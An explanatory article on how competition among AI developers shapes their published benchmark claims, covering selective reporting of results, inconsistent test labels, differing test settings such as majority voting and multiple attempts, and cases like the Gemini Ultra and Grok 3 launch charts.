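# How competition between AI companies shapes public claims about what their models can do

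## What AI companies compete for and why buyers rely on published scores

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Frontier developers are the few companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability available. At the end of 2026, the American ones include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu compete with them, mostly with models that are some way behind in capability. All of these companies seek customers, capital, staff, computing power and influence on policy, partly by telling the public what their models can do.

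### Customers, capital and the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

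Both companies lose money, so they need investors as much as customers. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), the shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at just over $97, and the sale raised roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development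 of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, it wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had asked for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

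*OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News in June 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately ordered staff to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. In 2026 the two companies raced to go public. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic filed on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Each saw listing first as a way to shape how investors would value such companies and to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI, a position with some value in politics as well as finance. Executives at both companies pressed their banks for news of the other's plans, and some banks that worked for both put up internal barriers to stop leaks.

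Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, called it "all-out war" and told Reuters that when either company releases something, people expect a release from the other soon after. His business depends on interest in who is ahead, which gives him some reason to overstate the rivalry. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

They also disagree about how to count revenue. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, Anthropic books the whole payment and later passes on the partner's share. OpenAI books only what is left after it has paid its own partner, Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner's share is $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in April that OpenAI considers Anthropic's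 figures inflated. Two of Reuters' sources said she wanted to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the principal in the sale and the cloud companies are distribution channels. The dispute complicates any comparison of the two companies' revenue, but companies publish test scores without even the auditors and accounting standards that apply to revenue.

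### Benchmarks, leaderboards and launch documents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A question in a school arithmetic benchmark might read, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many remain?" The answer is 24. A program sends the question to the model, picks the final number out of the reply and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. A model that gets 170 of 200 such questions right scores 85 per cent.

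Harder tests follow the same principle but use more elaborate grading. *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the rules used by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, models answer in free text, and a second language model decides whether each answer agrees with the key. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in which models change real software projects. The grade depends on whether the person in charge of the project would accept the change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

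Testers often combine several benchmarks into one index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Claude Opus 5.5 was four points better on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and GPT-6 Astra was four points better on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Both tests carry 15 per cent of the weight, so the two leads cancelled out. If the designers had judged science more important and given it 20 per cent and coding 10, the same test results would have reduced Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead by 0.4 points.

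A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by score on a benchmark or by users' votes. Arena runs the best-known leaderboard based on votes. A user types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the usual formula, ignoring ties, a model rated *d* points above another should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 comparisons in 100, and a lead of 25 means about 54.

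AI companies publish two kinds of document with a new model. The release announcement is a blog post or press release that introduces the model, usually with a table or chart comparing its scores with its rivals'. The system card, which far fewer people read, is a much longer technical and safety document that describes how the developer tested the model and what risks it found.

### What a buyer cannot see

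A law firm cannot tell how well a model reviews contracts just by looking at it. The model may handle the first ten contracts well but miss a clause in the four-hundredth, months later, and the firm will find out only if somebody checks. Economists call a product like this an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by using it. The seller knows much more from the start, including which tests it ran but did not publish, what data it trained on and where the model failed in internal use. In a 1970 paper on the used-car market, George Akerlof explained why this hurts honest sellers too. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only the price of an average car, so the owner of a good car needs proof that buyers will believe. For an AI company, the obvious form of proof is a test score.

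A buyer can run its own trial. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its own capability index. But most firms, unlike Epoch, don't employ people who evaluate models for a living, and by the time an ordinary firm finishes a careful trial, the AI companies may well have replaced the models it tested.

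A single score is easy to pass on. It fits in a headline or a memo to the finance department, and it lets a manager defend a purchase without understanding the product. But it leaves out details that can matter a great deal to a particular buyer. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor but did no better on a separate coding index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the main index and lost three on coding, so a firm that upgraded its programmers to it because of its main score would have bought a slightly worse coding tool. The score also leaves out cost. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points, but each task in the index costs $26.54 to run, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

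These figures at least come from a tester with no model of its own to sell, unlike the numbers in a release announcement, which come from the seller. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), independent testers have found that some models did worse than their developers had reported, and the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

### Why small gaps make first place worth more

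The leading models' scores have drawn closer together. In last year's edition of the AI Index, the best models of the top four companies spanned about 97 points on Arena. By March 2026, fewer than 25 points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. Stanford HAI expects competitive pressure to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. That makes sense for well-informed buyers, who would choose the cheaper of two nearly equal models.

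Independent rankings from autumn 2026 show a close race, and the leader differs from one ranking to another. The Arena figures below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figures for Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and predate the November releases.

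| Ranking | Basis | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, 17 November | Nine benchmarks | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 |
| Arena, 16 to 22 November | Users' blind votes | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1520 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, before November | Many benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |

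Claude Fable 5.2, first in the top row, came seventh on Arena with a score of 1503. By the formula above, voters would still prefer it to Google's leading model in about 47 out of 100 comparisons.

As the gap between two models shrinks, so does the difference in their usefulness, but first place still makes the same headline. In the first week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon stood one point above Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and also led Arena. The French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique reported the news in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026), whose title means "Google takes the lead, a single ranking is no longer enough."

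Narrow gaps also make it easier for a company to come first on at least one test. A company with a wide lead comes first on almost any test, but when companies are close, the leader depends on which test is used. In October five companies each had a model in first place on at least one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI could truthfully call itself first in mathematics while Anthropic called itself first in software engineering. New benchmarks create more first places to claim. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark they had launched the same month, while judging it weak at software engineering. First places are also short-lived. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the top of Arena on 27 September and lost the position to Gemini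 4 Argon four days later, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*.

A company near the top of the rankings can take first place easily but has little time to benefit from it. Rankings alone don't show how many sales or investors first place brings.

### From research papers to company announcements

For most of the history of machine learning, researchers announced record results in papers. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported a large drop in errors on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Reviewers at an academic conference had read their paper, which described the network layer by layer so that other groups could build it and check the result.

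OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 listed scores on many exams and benchmarks but withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Companies now publish their best results mainly in the release announcement, on the day the product goes on sale and with no outside review beforehand. Since 2025, researchers have begun to study how companies choose which scores to announce.

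Peer review, the older system, takes months and would struggle to keep up when a lead on Arena may last four days. Customers can try a new model on launch day, and firms such as Artificial Analysis publish their own scores soon after. Few papers in 2012 received that kind of check. But the company's figures come out first, and the company chooses which ones to show.

### From rivalry to claims to rivals' decisions

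Many people fear that this contest does harm beyond misleading a few customers. In the Financial Times article *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models. "Race dynamics" is the usual term for the pressure on each competitor to move faster or take more risk because the others might.

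Public claims play a part in such a race only if three things are true. Rivalry must change what companies say about their models, those statements must change what customers, investors, officials and competitors believe, and those beliefs must change what rival companies do, for instance by leading them to bring a launch forward or cut short a safety test. Each link needs its own evidence. A misleading chart is evidence for the first link but doesn't show whether readers believed it. A jump in a share price after a launch bears on the second. The third needs evidence closer to the decision itself, such as an internal message, testimony from people who were there, or a launch date that moved.

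The ChatGPT episode comes close to meeting that standard, because four people described Altman's order to Reuters. But OpenAI acted on word of a chatbot that Anthropic had not released. Rivalry can lead a company to rush out a product even when no competitor has made a public claim, so anyone who blames a published score for a competitor's haste has to show that the competitor would have moved more slowly without it.

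## How companies choose which test results to publish

A frontier developer can run a new model on hundreds of benchmarks, but its release announcement includes only a small selection of the scores. Selective reporting means publishing results that favour the company's own model and leaving out others. Outsiders rarely see the omitted results, so research on selective reporting has mostly started from what companies publish.

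In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They chose the developers based on model performance on Arena and presence in Stanford's AI Index for 2025. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu).

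The three researchers went through the announcements by hand. They counted a benchmark as highlighted only if the developer named it and gave scores for it in a main table or figure, according to the documentation of their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to know how companies advertise models to the general public. Twenty-seven of the 139 releases highlighted no benchmark. In their analysis, the researchers treated multiple sizes of a model launched together as one release, and the percentages they published fit a merged list of 94 announcements.

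### Few tests in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 per cent) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8 per cent of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent.

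Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by multiplying the number of developers that highlighted a test by the number of releases that featured it, then taking the square root. They didn't simply count appearances because some developers release models far more often than others. If one developer highlights test A in 16 releases and no other developer does, its score is √(1 × 16) = 4. If eight developers highlight test B in one release each, its score is √(8 × 8) = 8, so B ranks above A with half as many appearances.

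The table gives the ranks of six leading tests. Customers can use closed models only through services run by the developer or its partners, while anyone can download an open-weight model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
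| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

AIME 2025 is the most commonly reported test overall, though not within any of these groups, because all of them use it fairly often. Use of the other tests varies more between groups. A buyer choosing between a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one would often find LiveCodeBench results in one announcement and GPQA Diamond results in the other.

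Two announcements picked at random from the whole list would both include AIME 2025 scores only about one time in five. Without a shared test, anyone who wants to compare the models must rely on an independent tester or on the rival scores that one of the companies includes in its own table.

### One test under several names

Most readers rely on the company to tell them what a test measures, and companies describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and the paper that introduced it describes it as one. Yet Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that highlighted it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it to illustrate the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. xAI first called it a coding test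 and later put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba listed it variously under following instructions, "post-training" and "text". The researchers found similar inconsistencies across the other tests.

Not all of these labels mislead, so it would be wrong to conclude that nearly half of the announcements misdescribed the test. Hard programming problems do take reasoning, and "text" may just be a heading that separates written tasks from tasks with pictures. But a reader who sees a coding score from one company and a reasoning score from another may not realise that both come from LiveCodeBench, and could count one kind of success twice, as evidence of two different abilities.

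### Who writes the tests

Companies increasingly choose tests that people in the industry wrote. Among the highlighted benchmarks' authors, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39 per cent at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3 per cent, and for those that Western developers highlighted it was 64.5 per cent.

Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly written and then used to present its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own tests, including GraphWalks. The *benchmarking cultures 25* dataset lists OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4.1 as the original source of GraphWalks. When a company publishes a new test and its first scores on the same day, no competitor has had a chance to work on the test first. But the company may also know its customers' needs better than a university does, so a test isn't necessarily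 bad because a developer wrote it.

A single year of announcements is weak evidence for the decline in independent benchmarks that the researchers describe. Developers can use their own tests as soon as they write them, while outside tests take time to catch on, so the newest tests in any year's announcements will tend to come from the developers themselves, even if nothing has changed from the year before. In the 2025 data, more than half of the 36 in-house tests were new that year, compared with 28.1 per cent of all highlighted benchmarks.

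### General knowledge and general intelligence

About three quarters of the announcements (74.5 per cent) highlighted at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues read the papers that introduced them to find out what the tests were meant to measure.

The benchmarks MMMU and MMLU-Pro are explicitly meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Both draw on a 2024 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which divides the way to AGI into five levels of performance. The third, "Expert AGI", requires a system to do at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework doesn't specify which adults count as skilled or how many tasks make a wide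 range, so a benchmark score can't establish that a model has reached this level.

GPQA Diamond was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system when they can't easily check its answers. It consists almost entirely of chemistry (47 per cent) and physics (43 per cent), with some biology. Humanity's Last Exam is 41 per cent mathematics, and the paper introducing it warns that a high score alone would not demonstrate AGI.

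The problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Even a good chemistry and physics exam is weak evidence of general knowledge. Baack and colleagues go further, arguing that companies use such tests to imply that their models are closer to replacing human workers. This is their interpretation of the announcements, as they did not ask companies why they chose the tests or readers what they understood.

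Developers seem to keep publishing results from tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the times developers highlighted that test in 2025 came after the report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major faults in 137 of 500 questions checked from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. A test's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. Companies may have kept using Humanity's Last Exam because their rivals did, since dropping a test that rivals still report can look like hiding a bad result.

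### Five wins out of twenty

A company can give a misleading impression by choosing which accurate results to publish, even when the tests are sound.

Suppose two companies have equally good models and run both on the same 20 tests. On each test luck decides the winner, like a coin flip, and there are no ties. The 20 flips can fall in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. A given model wins four tests or fewer in 6,196 of them:

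1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

Suppose two companies' models are compared on 20 tests, and the winner of each test is as random as a fair coin toss. Each model has a 99.4 per cent chance of winning at least five tests, and the chance that both do is 98.8 per cent. Each company can then publish an accurate table of five tests in which its own model wins every one.

Readers will overrate the company's five wins out of five if they wrongly assume that it picked the tests in advance. The wins would then be impressive, since an equally good model would win all five only once in 32 attempts. But if the company chose the five from 20 after seeing the results, the wins are almost no evidence of which model is better. Even a clearly weaker model, with a 30 per cent chance of winning each test, has a 76 per cent chance of winning at least five of the 20.

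Results on real tests are less independent than coin flips, because a model that does well on one mathematics test will probably do well on the next. If all 20 tests measured exactly the same thing, one model would win all of them, and the other model's company would have no wins to publish. Publishing only the wins therefore works best when the tests are varied and the models are close, as the leading ones are in late 2026. Companies also have far more than 20 tests to choose from.

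The calculation shows how little dishonesty a flattering table requires. It cannot show how many companies choose their tests in this way.

### Other reasons why announcements differ

Baack and colleagues found that companies' announcements have few tests in common. That would happen if companies published only the results that favoured them, but one other possible reason is that their products differ. The dataset covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and its benchmarks include one for editing pictures and one for recognising speech. A company launching a speech model has no reason to report a score on a mathematics competition.

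Models that do similar jobs can also have different strengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated an overall capability for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

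Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies build for different strengths. If so, Anthropic has a legitimate reason to put coding tests first. But it would also put them first if it simply wanted to show its best results, so readers can't infer its motive from its choice of tests.

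New abilities need new tests, which companies have had little time to adopt. In the 2025 dataset, all 12 benchmarks for strategic planning and seven of the 13 for using software tools dated from that year. The paper introducing IMOAnswerBench, a mathematics test, came out in November 2025, too late for most of the year's model launches.

Tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to a guide to language models from iCompaas, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index for this reason. Because Artificial Analysis is an independent tester, its decision suggests that benchmarks also fall out of use for ordinary technical reasons. The same guide reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tasks and contamination (the presence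 of benchmark material in training data). Those may be good reasons, but a company can still choose when to act on them.

The figures also depend on what counts as one benchmark. Baack and colleagues counted the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME as two tests, while *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* counts all the yearly editions as one. To find benchmarks worth auditing, the paper pools the tests in five release reports from 2026, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and keeps those that appear in at least two. So companies still share some tests, and counting related tests as one would probably make the 2025 announcements look more alike.

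The design of the 2025 study also limits its findings. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the other two reviewed the decisions. Those judgements affect the results about types of ability, but not the 63.2 and 38.5 per cent figures, which are simple counts. The researchers had data from only one year, so they could not check whether announcements had less in common as competition grew.

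The study also had no developers free of competition to compare with. The closest comparison is with the ten fully open-source models, whose developers generally have less to sell. Of the benchmarks highlighted for these models, 55.1 per cent appeared only once, compared with 23.7 per cent for closed models. This is only weak evidence against commercial rivalry as the cause, because a test has fewer chances to appear a second time among ten models than among the 35 closed ones.

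Academic research does not provide a clear comparison either. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found researchers in most fields of machine learning concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, which makes the companies' scattered choices look unusual. It also cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks that found only a small minority came into wide use, which makes those choices look normal.

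### Evidence about the missing results

Baack and colleagues collected only results that companies published, so their data cannot show whether companies leave out other results. Others have since cited the study as evidence that they do. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper about a daily test of language models, cites it to support the claim that developers often publish their own evaluations selectively. The claim is plausible, but these citations add no evidence for it.

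In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan compared OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o with Anthropic's earlier announcement of Claude 3. OpenAI included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic used, and its selection also differed from the one in its GPT-4 announcement. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no scores to confirm it. Chan thought outright fraud was rare, and noted that companies can exaggerate unintentionally because it is hard to know how well a competitor's latest model performs.

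Ho and colleagues looked for statistical evidence that companies select which results to publish or train their models towards particular tests. They divided 19 recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score and ten on which none had. If companies favour flattering tests, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by 0.12 units on a scale on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, a difference equal to between two and three months of progress. But when the researchers divided the benchmarks at random, they got a gap at least that large in 10 to 37 per cent of attempts, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so chance could easily explain the difference.

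Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for this study and employs two of its five authors. The study's design matters more than its funding, because it counts a benchmark as published if any of the eight ever published a score on it. If OpenAI reports a test and Google leaves it out, the test counts as published for both companies. This method might detect a bias that all developers share, but it could easily miss selective reporting by a single company. Also, 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

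An earlier review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre puts more weight on motive. They examined about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that companies use benchmarks to attract customers and investors and to show their models beating rivals, which discourages self-criticism. This part of the review is mostly argument. They began with well-cited critical papers, followed the citations in both directions and kept work whose main subject was the failings of benchmarks, so their collection shows what critics think but not how common a practice is. They also acknowledge that scientists in general have little incentive to publicise weaknesses, so commercial rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

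The review cites a study in which Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks for language models. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or a report of statistical significance. These gaps make it harder for an outsider to check a published score or fill in one that a company has left out, so a company could more easily cherry-pick results without anyone noticing.

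In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmarks bring prestige, trust and influence to well-funded companies, and that individually defensible decisions can still add up to an unjust system. They think it necessary to assume economic and political motives behind the overselling of results, but concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

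FrontierMath is a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to promote its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, and the two organisations kept their partnership quiet until the launch. They failed to disclose an interest, which is different from hiding a bad score.

The other example is closer to direct evidence because an insider described the selection, although only at one company and for one family of models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview about the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

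## How test settings and charts change a comparison

A benchmark's name identifies the questions a model faced but not the test settings, which consist of the instructions, the number of attempts, how long the model may reason, the tools and software around it, and the grading method. Two figures in the same row of a launch table can come from different settings, in which case the settings account for part of the gap between them.

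The guide *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as depending on the model, its settings, the surrounding software and the scoring method. Its author bets that small changes to each would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. Nobody has tested this broadly, but companies' own documents show how much a single change can alter a score.

### From the prompt to the grade

The first choice is how to word the request. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) often improves its results. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it used this technique to report a score of 88.7 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The rival scores shown beside it came from tests that didn't use the technique. GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent under the rivals' method, as Chan pointed out, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from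 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the technique but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

Testers choose a model's reasoning effort, which is how much working it may do before it answers. More effort usually raises both the cost and the score. Testers also decide how much time to give the model and which tools to allow, such as web search or a place to run code. On a test of attacks on recent software flaws, OpenAI reported 39.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the lower figure to a 300-turn limit in a footnote. Sol reached 11.5 per cent when it hit fewer limits, which makes Astra's success rate about three times Sol's rather than seven times.

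The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. It gives the model the task, carries out the model's commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares coding models inside their makers' own products, with Astra in Codex and Claude in Claude Code, so its coding index ranks combinations of model and harness.

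The grading method can also affect a score. A program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, while a language model acting as judge can be inconsistent or biased. The choice of tasks can affect the score too. In April 2025 OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified out of its results for GPT-4.1 because they would not run reliably on its systems. It said counting them as failures would cut the score from 54.6 to 52.1 per cent.

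### Several attempts at each question

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem on 40 per cent of attempts, four attempts will all fail with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13, so at least one will succeed 87 per cent of the time. Researchers call this measure pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, requires every attempt to succeed, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time with four attempts. A company could therefore truthfully publish 87, 40 or 3 per cent for the same model on the same problem, depending on the measure it chose.

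The formula applies to a single problem, and it can give a badly wrong result when applied to the average score for a whole benchmark. If a model always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't raise its score. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the formula predicts that it would have solved 96 per cent within four. Readers therefore can't convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score themselves, and need the company to publish both.

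In majority voting, the tester also collects many answers to a question, say 64, but submits only the most common one. Pass@*k* counts a question as solved if any of the *k* answers is correct, but someone has to identify the correct answer to use it. That is realistic in programming, where a user can run each attempt against a set of checks, but less so for a question whose answer the user doesn't know.

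Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If every attempt at a question gives either the right answer or the same tempting wrong one, and a model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority vote of 63 attempts will be right about 95 per cent of the time. For a model that is right 40 per cent of the time, the vote will be right only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single attempt. But at least one of that model's 63 attempts would almost certainly be right, so it would score nearly full marks on pass@63.

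### Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its launch table showed the model scoring 90.0 per cent on MMLU and GPT-4 scoring 86.4 per cent. Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on the test, and put the experts' score at 89.8 per cent. The two models were tested under different settings, which the table labelled. Gemini Ultra's score came from a form of voting that used 32 reasoned answers to each question, while GPT-4 was given five worked examples and answered each question once. Google's technical report gave both models' results under both methods.

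| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 was ahead under the older method. Google's method took the majority answer only when enough of the 32 answers agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely answer. Always taking the majority answer would have given Gemini Ultra 85.0 per cent. Google said in the report that the model was most accurate with this approach. That is a fair reason to report the result, and Gemini also scored higher when both models were tested this way. But the headline gap of 3.6 points matched neither row of the table, and the claim about human experts depended entirely on the more elaborate method.

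In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Grok's top score, 93.3 per cent, came from taking its most common answer across 64 attempts at each problem. The chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same method, and OpenAI employees objected publicly. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another. BusinessGhana counted the Grok chart among the benchmark controversies that had become common in the industry.

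A month later, Google's launch table for Gemini 2.5 Pro put single and multiple attempts in separate rows. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 per cent and o3-mini-high 86.5 per cent, so the order in xAI's chart depended on the voting. Google said in its notes that its own scores came from single attempts, averaged over several trials on the smaller benchmarks, and that it had taken rivals' scores from their own reports. Separating the rows did not disadvantage Google, since its model did well on single attempts, but it let readers see how the models compared on single attempts, which xAI's chart had hidden.

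### How much of a lead is luck

Even with identical settings, a score is an estimate. The questions in a benchmark stand in for a much larger set that its authors might have written, and a model may happen to do better on the chosen ones. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

GPQA Diamond, the science test, has 198 questions. At a score of 90 per cent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 4 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to one point would take nearly 3,500.

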